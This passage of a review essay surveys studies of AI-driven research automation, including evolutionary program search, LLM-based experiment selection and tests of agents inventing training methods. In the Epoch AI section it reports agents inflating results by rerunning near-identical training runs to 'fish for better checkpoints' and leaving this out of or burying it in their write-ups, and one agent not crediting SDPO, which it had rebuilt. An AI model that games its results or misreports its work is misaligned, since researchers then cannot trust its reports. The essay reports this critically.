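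Smith ran each of ten versions of the loop ten times, with a main budget of 15 iterations per run. As a control, about 200 fresh agents each wrote one algorithm without seeing any scores. The minimal loop received only the task, the evaluator's interface, a baseline program and its last attempt. The table gives each method's average score on the data used for the search, and the score of its best algorithm on separate data from 53 proteins.

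| Method | Average score in the search | Best score on separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| Best of 15 independent agents | 0.846 | 0.876 |
| Minimal loop | 0.890 | 0.874 |

The full method did worse in the search than independent agents, even though it used 111 million tokens per run, compared with about 15 million for 15 independent agents. Seven of the ten loops failed to beat the independent agents whose prompt left out the scientific steps. The agent's predictions were also poor. Depending on the version, 32% to 61% of results fell within the range it had predicted, and that share did not improve during a run.

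The minimal loop clearly beat independent sampling on the data it was optimising, but the advantage disappeared on separate data. In another version of the loop, one run's score on separate data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while its search score kept rising. Independent sampling had the same problem to some extent. In one of the two pools of independent agents, the algorithm with the highest search score was among those that did badly on separate data, so a researcher who drew more samples was more likely to choose it.

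Smith concludes that language-model agents sample and recombine what they learned in training and do not reason beyond it. One experiment with one task and one model, GLM-4.7, is too narrow to establish that. Ten runs per version were also too few to reliably detect the smaller differences between versions of the loop. The figures for separate data are for the best of many algorithms Smith tested there, so they show what each method could produce, not what a user would have picked. The experiment does show that making an agent write hypotheses and predictions can cost a lot without improving the search.

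### Hill sampling

If elaborate loops add so little, a much simpler one might do as well. Beck and colleagues' hill sampling uses no islands or database. A language model writes 512 separate edits of the current best program, the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well, and the process repeats. Hill sampling has the same acceptance rule as blind local search, such as Karpathy's autoresearch, but it draws on 512 informed proposals at every step.

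Beck and colleagues tested it on three of AlphaEvolve's problems, using a different open-weight model with 20 to 32 billion parameters for each. The control was repeated sampling, which always edited the original program. Both methods made the same number of model requests and put one program in each prompt, so each request probably used a similar amount of compute.

On circle packing, hill sampling reached 2.635983085 after 14 rounds, or 7,168 programs, in under five hours on eight GPUs. Only versions of hill sampling reached the top score in the comparison. Beck and colleagues call the score a new record among published methods, but it beat the old one by less than one part in a hundred million. The result is better evidence that a very simple loop can reach the same limit as complicated ones than that it can outperform them.

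On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, hill sampling took 70 rounds to reach 0.380898, compared with 0.380923 for AlphaEvolve. Repeated sampling did well on average, but none of its runs matched hill sampling's best. On sums and differences of sets, all the methods reached about the same score, and hill sampling's best was 1.1095. AlphaEvolve had reached 1.1584 and later work 1.21, so better solutions existed, but the methods didn't find them with more samples or more rounds.

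Without the starting knowledge in the initial program, hill sampling got much worse results on the Erdős problem but the same best score on circle packing. Beck and colleagues also trained the model's weights during the search. On circle packing, this improved the average program but worsened the best one, which is the only one that counts in this kind of search. Most of the time went into writing programs rather than running them, so ranking proposals before testing them would have saved little time.

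### Faster code for least squares

The most favourable recent evidence for evolution on a practical problem comes from Pirazzini and Lange (2026), *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*. Least squares fits a linear relationship to data by minimising the squared errors. Researchers have worked on fast methods for decades, and the standard software is highly optimised. Pirazzini and Lange used ShinkaEvolve to search for programs that were faster on a particular kind of data and accurate enough for the purpose. A 200-generation search took about three hours and cost about $10.

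On a particle physics data set with a million rows, the evolved program was twice as fast as the best existing method at medium accuracy. To find out what evolution contributed, the researchers also drew 200 independent samples from the same language models, all starting from the same program. On one artificial task, the best sample was 1.48 times as fast as the starting program and the evolved program was 1.71 times as fast, which made it 1.16 times as fast as the best sample. On a second task, the evolved program was 1.15 times as fast as the best sample.

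These gains are useful, but independent sampling achieved most of the improvement. The comparison gave both methods the same number of programs. With the same number of tokens, sampling could probably have produced more. The comparison also covered only two tasks, and Lange is one of ShinkaEvolve's developers. Good instructions mattered more than the choice between sampling and evolution. With a basic starting program and less background information, 200 samples produced no improvement.

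Pirazzini and Lange also compared evolution with TPE, the classical optimiser that did well on Karpathy's task. They used their own expertise to build a broad list of settings for TPE to search, including the type of solver, its numerical precision and its stopping rule. Over ten runs each, the evolved programs were on average 5% faster than those from TPE. With a narrower list from an earlier study, TPE didn't beat the best existing solver. Evolution didn't need such a list, because the language models could propose the alternatives themselves. On one task, TPE also improved a good program that evolution had found, making it 1.11 times as fast after 50 trials on three of its numerical settings.

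## Choosing which experiment to run: informed selection against random selection

AlphaEvolve and similar systems can run nearly every program their language model writes, because most tests take seconds or minutes. Training a model, however, can take a day or more, and a language model can suggest far more changes than a research team can try. The team or its software then has to choose which suggestions to run.

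Researchers can measure how much knowledge helps in choosing experiments, separately from its other uses. They give two selectors the same list of proposals and the same budget, and have one choose at random. In the experiments below, language models or people wrote the proposals, so random choice, like independent sampling, isn't blind.

### What a good judge is worth

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected and ran 288 changes to programs for eight old Kaggle contests. They then asked five language models to predict each new score from the task, the current code and the proposed change. Actual results explained 49% of the variance (R²) in the predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, and 13% for the worst, Kimi K3.

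Suppose predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the square root of R². A change predicted to be z standard deviations better than average will then be ρz standard deviations better on average. The top prediction in a list is about as many standard deviations above average as the best actual result, so a single choice, the top-ranked change, closes on average a share ρ of the gap between an average change and the best one. By this formula, Opus 5.5 would close 70% of the gap and Kimi K3 36%.

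Other studies report how often a judge picks the better of two candidates. Under the same assumptions, this accuracy equals 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so we can convert between accuracy and ρ. The last column of the table shows how many candidates we would have to draw at random from a list of 16 for the best of them to be as good as the judge's single pick.

| Pairs judged correctly | Share of the best candidate's advantage | Equivalent random picks |
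|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1 |
| 60% | 31% | 2 |
| 67% | 51% | 3 |
| 75% | 71% | 6 |
| 80% | 81% | 8 |
| 90% | 95% | 13 |
| 100% | 100% | 16 |

A judge who is right 75% of the time, which corresponds to Opus 5.5's result, saves five runs out of six. With a list of 100 candidates, one pick by the same judge would do as well as about 16 random ones, so selection becomes more valuable when proposals are easy to produce. But the number of random picks that one informed pick can match never exceeds the length of the list, because running every candidate is certain to find the best one.

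The 70% figure is probably too high for ordinary research. Bansal and colleagues wanted a wide range of results, so in half of the cases they asked for changes that would worsen the score. Telling a harmful change from a helpful one is easier than ranking changes that were all meant to help. Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, R² was 0.81 on one contest and 0.02 on another.

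### Meta's research preference models

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of experiment selection inside a working research agent. The agent keeps a tree of programs for a machine learning task and always tries to improve the one with the best validation score. At each step, a language model with 27 billion parameters writes 15 possible changes, and the agent runs one of them.

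They compared three ways of choosing that candidate. The first was random choice. In the second, the same language model read the plans and code, along with earlier programs and their scores, and compared the candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament. In the third, an agent first ran pilot experiments of up to five minutes, such as training on part of the data or for fewer epochs, and the language model then used the results to choose.

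They also built an oracle that ran all 15 candidates at every step and kept the one with the best validation score, but counted only the chosen candidate's running time. Each method had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 tasks, with ten repetitions.

| Selection method | Average score | Gap closed | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.684 | 0% | 24 |
| Judging plans and code | 0.711 | 42% | 14.9 |
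| Judging after pilot experiments | 0.729 | 70% | 15.5 |
| Oracle | 0.748 | 100% | – |

The budget ratio was therefore about 1.6 for both informed methods. An oracle that used the hidden test scores instead of validation scores reached 0.759. With that score as the ceiling, the share of the gap closed falls to 36% and 60%.

On this scale, 0 is the worst result of any agent and 1 is the best published result, and equal steps correspond to equal percentage reductions in error. On a task where the worst agent gets 50% of answers wrong and the best published error is 5%, random choice would end with an error of 10.4%, the two informed methods with 9.7% and 9.3%, and the oracle with 8.9%. Even the oracle, which selects perfectly at each step, gains only 1.5 percentage points over random choice, because the agent already produces good programs when it chooses at random.

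The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either kind of judge beat a run with random selection about 59% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals only just exclude 50%, with lower limits of 50.7% and 50.2%.

Pilot experiments made the judgments much more accurate. On 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs, three leading language models chose the better program 65% to 67% of the time by reading alone. Accuracy was 79% with five minutes of pilot experiments, 83% with thirty minutes and 84% with four hours. These pairs came from other tasks and excluded near-ties, so the figures don't apply exactly to the full runs. But under the bell-curve formula, 65–67% accuracy corresponds to closing roughly 45–50% of the gap, and 79% accuracy to closing 78%, not far from the 42% and 70% that Foster and colleagues measured over whole runs.

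Better judgment didn't improve the budget ratio, because the pilot experiments used the run's own GPU time. They slowed the agent down at first and helped only later. Judging by reading alone took 0.66 hours of computation per run, which the main comparison left out. Including that time lowers the method's score from 0.711 to 0.708.

### Amazon's research world models

Past experiments are another source of knowledge. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a record of earlier results helps a language model choose which experiment to run. They used 2,653 experiments that had taken a total of 171,862 GPU-hours. These covered nine settings, ranging from training small language models to speeding up a finished model.

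A selector saw 16 proposed changes and picked three to run. Its regret is the gain from the best of the 16 minus the gain from the best of its three. If the best change on the list would lower the loss by 0.020 and the best of the chosen three lowers it by 0.015, the regret is 0.005. An oracle has a regret of zero, so the gap closed between random choice and the oracle is one minus the ratio of the selector's regret to the regret of random choice.

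Wang and colleagues tested the selector in five settings, all of which trained small language models from scratch. For each one, they gave the selector records only from the other four, after removing the test changes and anything nearly identical to them. The table gives average regret in bits per byte.

| Selector | Average regret | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0111 | 0% |
| Ridge regression, with records | 0.0049 | 56% |
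| Nearest neighbours, with records | 0.0046 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5, no records | 0.0025 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5, with records | 0.0012 | 89% |

The language model had no records of earlier results, but it did much better than random choice and better than two statistical methods that had such records. One example shows why. The nearest-neighbour method predicts that a change will do what similar changes did before. It predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would improve the Nanochat model by 0.018, because similar variants had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon. The language model took this into account and predicted that the variant would make Nanochat worse by 0.035, and the measured decline was 0.036. Across all the choices on Nanochat, both statistical methods had nearly twice the regret of random choice.

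The additional benefit of records, a fall in regret from 0.0025 to 0.0012, is less certain than the advantage over random choice, which was much larger and appeared in all five settings. When the researchers trained the unchanged reference models three times each, the scores had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.006. They ran each proposed change only once, so some of the "best" changes were probably lucky. They averaged regret over 200 random divisions into lists of 16, but every division reused the same results from the same 71 changes.

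The evidence for using records is stronger when they come from the same setting. Wang and colleagues gave 13 language models 320 earlier results from one setting and asked them to rank 160 new changes. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without the records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so even the lowest correlation with records exceeded the highest without. Raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level raised it to 0.89.

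Producing the records takes compute, however. At that setting's average of about 18 GPU-hours per experiment, 320 experiments would take about 5,700 GPU-hours. Only a laboratory that would have run the experiments anyway gets the benefit of the records without extra compute. Using the records is inexpensive by comparison. Asking the model to score 16 candidates cost about $6, while a typical experiment cost about $127.

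Choosing experiments was harder in the settings that didn't involve training from scratch. With records from the same setting, the language model closed 67% of the gap in teaching a small model mathematics, 80% in training a model to write code and 41% in speeding up a finished model. Nearest neighbours closed 62% in the last case, so a language model isn't always the best way to use past results.

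### From one choice to a whole project

A good selector's advantage usually shrinks over the many choices in a project. Wang and colleagues ran an eight-round version of their test in one of the language-model settings. Each round added 16 new proposals, the selector picked three, and unchosen proposals stayed on the list. After 24 picks from 128 proposals, the selector that started with records from the same setting had found a best change 15.8% better than the best one found without records. With records from other settings, the improvement was 11.6%. For single choices in this setting, records from the same setting had cut regret by 75%, and records from other settings had cut it by about 50%.

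These percentages measure different things, since regret is what a selector misses and gain is what it achieves. When a selector already misses little, removing most of its regret adds little to its total gain. The longer project also gives the weaker selector two ways to catch up. It can return to a good proposal it passed over in the first round, and it can learn from its own experiments. A selector that starts with no records has 21 results to learn from by the last round.

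The test did not include random choice, but a calculation shows that random choice also narrows the gap over more rounds. Suppose the gains follow a normal distribution. In one round, the best of three random picks is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and the best of all 16 candidates is 1.77 above, so random choice gets 48% of the possible gain. After eight rounds, the best of 24 random picks is 1.95 above and the best of all 128 candidates is 2.59 above, so random choice gets 75%. A perfect selector's lead falls from a factor of 2.1 to 1.3, although both selectors still run the same fraction of the proposals.

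This calculation assumes that successes don't build on one another. Every proposal in Wang and colleagues' test was a change to the same fixed starting point, so finding a good one early didn't improve later ones. In Meta's agent, a chosen program could become the starting point for the next step, so good choices could build on one another. Even so, picking the best of 15 at every step for 24 hours raised the score only from 0.684 to 0.748.

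### When experiments depend on one another

AgentX is a system of language-model agents that improves the models behind commercial recommendations. In *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), its developers, Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, used 473 of its past experiments to compare ways of choosing the next one. Each selector chose up to 20 experiments, one at a time, and received the recorded result after each choice, so no experiment had to be run again.

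Some experiments introduced a method from a research paper, some refined an earlier result, and some combined several earlier results. A selector could choose a refinement or combination only after choosing the earlier experiments that it was based on.

The main comparison covered four collections of experiments and five selectors, with three runs each. Two selectors used no language model; one chose at random, and the other followed up the best result so far. In the other three, an agent read the code of the available candidates before choosing. The agent chose freely in one, a fixed rotation set the type of experiment it could choose in another, and in the third a bandit algorithm set the type, favouring those that had worked well so far. The score is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

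| Selector | Best AUC, 348 experiments | Best AUC, 69 experiments | Picks to reach the best of 21 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.7823 | 0.8211 | 18.0 |
| Following the best result | 0.7791 | 0.8209 | 13.3 |
| Fixed rotation, agent picks | 0.7807 | 0.8210 | 14.7 |
| Bandit, agent picks | 0.7825 | 0.8216 | 16.7 |
| Agent chooses freely | 0.7800 | 0.8210 | 10.7 |

No selector was consistently best. In the largest collection, random choice did better on average than three of the four alternatives, and the fourth, the bandit, had a tiny lead that came mostly from a single run. Retraining the same program in that collection gave AUCs with a standard deviation of 0.0022, so three runs can't separate selectors this close. In the smallest collection, the agent with a free choice was fastest, and random choice needed 1.7 times as many picks. That ratio is close to Meta's 1.6, but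 the agent's three runs ranged from 7 to 16 picks.

As in architecture search, random choice did well partly because few of the options were bad. People and agents had already chosen every experiment in the collection, and had often extended the promising ones. The developers set a target of 0.001 above the existing business model, and 46 of the 60 runs reached it with their first pick.

Dependencies between experiments created another difficulty. The largest collection included 83 combinations of earlier experiments, but none was chosen in any of the 15 runs. In the nine runs with an agent, no combination became available, because the agent never picked all the experiments required for any one of them. In the smallest collection, the best result came from a combination of two earlier experiments, so a selector had to choose both before it could choose the combination. A selector that predicts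 only the next result does not consider which later experiments a choice would make available.

The 36 runs with an agent took about seven hours and 97.5 million tokens in total. Neither random choice nor following the best result used any language-model tokens.

### Predicting which of two ideas works better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 could tell which of two competing methods from a published paper had won on most of the paper's benchmarks, without seeing the results. They trained it on 6,000 older pairs of methods and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. It then chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, up from about 52% before training.

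Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five people on each. Their majority vote was right on 48.9%, no better than chance, while the trained system was right on 64.4%. Counting only the best person on each topic, identified using the answers, raised human accuracy only to 60%.

The gap between the system and the majority vote is seven pairs out of 45, so its size is uncertain. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each prediction and worked from summaries. A researcher planning a project would read the papers and perhaps run a small test first, which helped Meta's agent most. Still, the result suggests that quick expert opinion poorly predicts which of two plausible methods will perform better.

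The scoring rule understates the language models' accuracy. Wen and colleagues asked the models each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted an inconsistent pair of answers as wrong, while the human experts answered each question only once. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, point out that guessing at random both times scores 25% under this rule. GPT-4.1's 52% before training, which Wen and colleagues treat as chance, may therefore reflect some real knowledge.

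A small model can also learn the task. Mule and colleagues trained an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on results from public leaderboards. It chose correctly on 77.1% of new pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Much of that lead was specific to the kind of data it trained on. On newer leaderboards outside language processing, the best of the small trained models scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Most of the trained models also favoured recent ideas on the easiest pairs, where the newer idea tended to be better. That bias would help little when all the proposals are new.

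Wen and colleagues tested this situation with 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had spent about 100 hours each implementing. Their system correctly predicted whether an idea would beat its baseline for 21 of the 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

Training on past runs also helps with more detailed predictions. In *MLE-World* (2026), a model trained on the results of earlier programs correctly predicted the output of 77.9% of new ones, compared with 41.1% for the best language model without that training.

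A judge with modest accuracy can still be useful inside a search. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, gave language models a report on the data and two candidate programs, and the models chose the better program 61.5% of the time. An agent that made such predictions before running anything converged six times as fast as agents that ran their candidates, and scored 6% higher. By the bell-curve formula, one pick from a list of 16 by a judge this accurate is worth only about two random picks. The agent's other features or a longer list of candidates probably account for the rest of the speedup. Convergence speed is also a different measure from a budget ratio at a fixed score.

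### Outcomes, opinions and citations

All these tests compare a selector's choices with measured results. Other tests of research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, compare them with expert opinion. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher confidently preferred one by a wide margin. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best language model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance.

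Nobody carried out the proposals, so a high score on TASTE means agreement with these researchers, who may be wrong. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues had them discuss the proposals in pairs and kept only the confident judgments. In the transcripts, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and 23% came from different expectations about what would work, which an experiment could settle.

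Agreement among experts can be weak evidence of their accuracy. In Wen and colleagues' data, individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The majority was right on only about half of the pairs.

Baig and colleagues have a good reason for using opinions, because much of AI safety research concerns questions that no available experiment can settle, such as the risks of systems that don't exist yet. TastyBench, a 2025 benchmark, instead uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. This at least reflects what other researchers did afterwards, but they may cite a paper because it was early, well known or easy to build on, so a model that predicts citations well may be predicting popularity.

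*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also measures outcomes, but it tests more than the ability to choose from a list. The model designs its own experiments on eight unpublished research tasks, and a separate coding agent carries them out, so programming skill matters less. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human attempt to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.4). The scoring rule counts the weaker side's full 40 hours even if it stopped improving earlier, which can make the stronger side look more efficient. *TasteVal* also compares the model with experts rather than with random choice, so it doesn't show how much the model or the experts gain from knowledge.

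Scoring by outcomes can also undervalue diagnostic experiments, so the AgentX replay left them out. In one case, a model ranked items well but predicted the wrong totals. A diagnostic experiment made the penalty for such errors ten times as heavy, and the model's correction hardly changed. The experiment's AUC was 0.7751, compared with 0.7789 for the model under investigation, so a selector that considered only the next score would have rejected it. But it showed that a heavier penalty would not solve the problem. The agents then calculated a correction directly from the training data, which reduced the error in the totals by about 23%.

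## Inventing a new training method: human researchers and AI agents

To invent a training method, a researcher has to come up with a new idea instead of choosing one from someone else's list, make it work in code, and show that it beats existing methods. The search space is every program that could train a model, which is far too large for blind search, so researchers instead compare AI agents with people, or compare different ways of running agents.

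These comparisons should distinguish invention from tuning. Tuning changes the values of settings the code already has, while invention adds a mechanism the code lacked. An agent can improve a score a great deal by tuning alone.

### Epoch AI's test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test built by the research group Epoch AI. The tested models had to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on text, that beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch compared the technique's gain with that of self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a recent human invention that the models had never seen.

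*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a weakness of reinforcement learning on code and mathematics that SDPO addresses. The usual methods learn from one score per attempt. If a 300-token program crashes, it scores 0, and the score doesn't indicate which tokens caused the crash. The computer often prints an error message, but the usual methods ignore it. SDPO shows the message to the model that wrote the program, which changes the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its failed attempt. Training then moves the model towards assigning those probabilities without seeing the message. This gives the model a signal for every token without a stronger model as its teacher. Like a gradient, SDPO extracts much more information from each test than a single score contains.

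GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither invented anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time it achieved only 15%, and Sol seems to have got even that by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary randomly between runs, the best of ten runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, even when the technique has no effect. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A researcher using such an agent would have to check all its results, so it would save less labour.

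### When the model already knows the answer

While Epoch was finishing the study, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. So the test could show whether these models could make SDPO work, but not whether they could invent it.

Astra got the highest score of any agent by rebuilding part of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and presented another change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score. Neither agent matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

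Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that was already known to work. An agent in the main test could have had an equally good idea and dropped it for the same reason, so a low score there doesn't prove that the agent lacked ideas. Owen and Bye conclude that generating ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

The 15% figure compares an agent with a successful human project rather than a typical one, because Epoch chose SDPO after it had worked. It leaves out the training methods that people tried and abandoned, and a fair budget ratio between researchers and agents would have to include the compute spent on those methods. The test also covers only one invention, and an agent might do better on another.

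### Two unpublished research questions

Epoch's agents had a score to improve, but in much research people first have to decide what would count as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked authors of those papers to review the results as conference submissions. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was designed for.

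The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of language-model use and additional GPU credit. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the dense writing and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. The detector agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

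Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents gave up on them too soon. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests on artificial data. It then spent the rest of the six days on a paper about its negative result.

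Small experiments can lead an agent to discard good ideas. If an experiment detects a real improvement only 30% of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test will discard 70% of the good ones. Dropping an idea only after three failed tests would reduce that to 34%.

After this early stage, the agents behaved like a local search that never restarts. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have handed the question to a fresh copy of the model, but they rarely did. Both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

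Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This agent found a real data set but otherwise failed in much the same way. It also used up its $3,000 in just over two days, before properly testing its best candidate.

The researchers had to fix one software bug, but the agents did the rest of the engineering themselves, including setting up GPUs, running hundreds of experiments and repairing other faults. Running an experiment without errors is easier than working out why a promising method has failed, so this is consistent with Epoch's finding that agents struggle to carry out ideas. The older models tested on *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 research tasks, similarly showed promise on tasks that mainly needed code but did worse at designing algorithms and managing long projects.

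Two projects are a small sample, and the human reviewers were not neutral, because they had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. The AI reviewer had no such stake and never accepted a draft, but it might have rejected good papers too. The task also required a paper, so an agent had to write one even if it had no useful result. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Epoch's result for that model may understate what Anthropic's technology could do.

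### Testing hundreds of ideas

An agent with poor judgment might still succeed if it could test hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that work best. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. A language model proposes ideas in words and turns each one into code changes, and a cluster of GPUs runs the modified code in parallel.

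They tried it on two problems. The pre-training problem was to train a language model with 124 million weights faster. Each idea ran for 25 minutes on eight GPUs and was scored by its final loss. The post-training problem was to make a model with 1.5 billion weights better at mathematics, starting from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with other answers to the same question.

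The main search was evolutionary, with a language model supplying the mutations. The model wrote new ideas in the first round. In later rounds, it combined earlier ideas that had beaten the starting code and also wrote ideas that had to differ from what it had already tried. Ten rounds produced 500 post-training ideas and 800 pre-training ideas per model. The table gives the best result from three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

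| | Post-training: accuracy | Pre-training: time to reach target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Evolutionary search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The best human post-training result came from a student on a Stanford course that set the same problem as an assignment. The search's lead of 0.6 points over that result could easily be luck. The human pre-training record came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which people build on each other's improvements. People made training 17 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times for the search. The search was at some disadvantage because it optimised the loss after 25 minutes rather than the time to reach the target, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

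Si and colleagues also compared evolution with independent sampling on the pre-training problem, using GPT-5 for both. The two methods did about equally well with 80 ideas each, but evolution was clearly ahead with 160 and 240. Comparing the methods by number of ideas is reasonable here because each test took about 3.3 GPU-hours, which probably cost more than the tokens. The comparison covers only one model and one problem, but the result makes sense because a training recipe can accumulate many separate improvements.

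### Why reinforcement learning did not find better ideas

The researchers then tried to train a language model to produce better ideas, using the measured results as its reward. They used Qwen3-30B, a smaller open-weight model, so the results aren't directly comparable with the evolutionary search. On the post-training problem, the average score of the model's ideas rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds, with failed runs counted as zero. The best score in each round did not clearly rise.

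The model had learned to favour simple ideas. In pre-training, 51 of its first 128 ideas were versions of two changes: replacing one method of normalisation with another, and averaging saved copies of the weights. By round 68, these made up 119 of 128 ideas. More complicated ideas crashed more often, and ideas that crashed earned no reward.

A search for inventions needs variety because only its best result matters, and training can reduce variety enough to make the best idea worse even as the average improves. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 128 ideas is on average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. If training raises the mean by one standard deviation but halves the spread, the best of 128 is on average only 2.3 of the original standard deviations above the original mean.

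### How much of the gain was tuning

Si and colleagues had a language model sort the ideas from the evolutionary search into tuning ideas, which needed only changes to settings in the original code, and algorithmic ideas, which needed new code. The table shows how much the best idea of each kind improved on the starting code.

| Problem and model | Tuning, share of ideas | Best tuning idea | Best algorithmic idea |
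|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, GPT-5 | 5% | +2.2 points | +12.0 points |
| Post-training, Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | +21.4 points | +19.4 points |
| Post-training, Opus 4.5 | 4% | +2.4 points | +13.6 points |
| Pre-training, GPT-5 | 15% | −0.060 loss | −0.085 loss |
| Pre-training, Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | −0.047 loss | −0.047 loss |
| Pre-training, Opus 4.5 | 9% | −0.108 loss | −0.114 loss |

In pre-training, Opus 4.5's best tuning idea achieved 95% of the gain of its best algorithmic idea, although the model proposed about ten times as many algorithmic ideas as tuning ideas. The two kinds are hard to separate completely, because the model's winning recipe combined several architecture changes with tuning and weight averaging, and an idea the judge counted as tuning may have built on earlier code changes.

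The best post-training result was a useful discovery about the problem, but it used an older method rather than a new one. Sonnet 4.5 found that a plain policy gradient, the kind Zoph and Le used for architecture search in 2016, worked better here than GRPO. Sonnet 4.5 kept GRPO's comparison of each answer with the group's average score, removed two other parts, which reweight old answers and limit the size of each update, and then tuned the settings precisely.

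Some proposals did look like real inventions. Several closely resembled ideas in papers from the previous three months, which the models had not looked up. But a plausible description is weak evidence that an idea works. Sonnet 4.5 proposed using attention weights to find the tokens that contributed most to a correct answer and strengthening the updates for those tokens. This method addresses much the same problem as SDPO, but it scored 45.2%, below the starting code.

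### The baseline needs tuning too

The post-training results also show how a poorly tuned baseline can exaggerate an invention. GPT-5's best algorithmic idea raised accuracy from 48% to 60%, which looks like a major advance. A simple older method with better settings reached 69.4%. GPT-5's idea might improve that method as well, or it might add nothing once the settings are right. To find out, researchers would have to tune both versions with the same budget and calculate

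gain from the invention = best tuned score with it − best tuned score without it.

Human inventions need the same check, because researchers usually spend more time tuning their own method than the one they compare it with. With equal training, MnasNet's lead over a human design was about half the published figure.

Contests like the nanoGPT speedrun reduce this problem, because each new entry has to beat the current record and everyone has a reason to tune that record first. In October 2024, Muon, an optimiser that came out of original research on the contest's code, cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, according to the LessWrong post *an apple picking model for ai r and d*.

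Muon treats the update to each layer as a matrix rather than a list of separate numbers. Any matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and a few directions often dominate a raw update. Muon makes the amounts nearly equal by a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. In its simplest form, this replaces the scaled update X by

1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

several times. A direction with strength s then gets strength 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, while a strength of 1 stays at 1. Muon uses a faster version of the formula. Lion makes every weight move by the same distance, and Muon does something similar for every direction in a layer. Its designers could use linear algebra to decide what to try, whereas Lion's update came from random mutation.

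### From one invention to a long record

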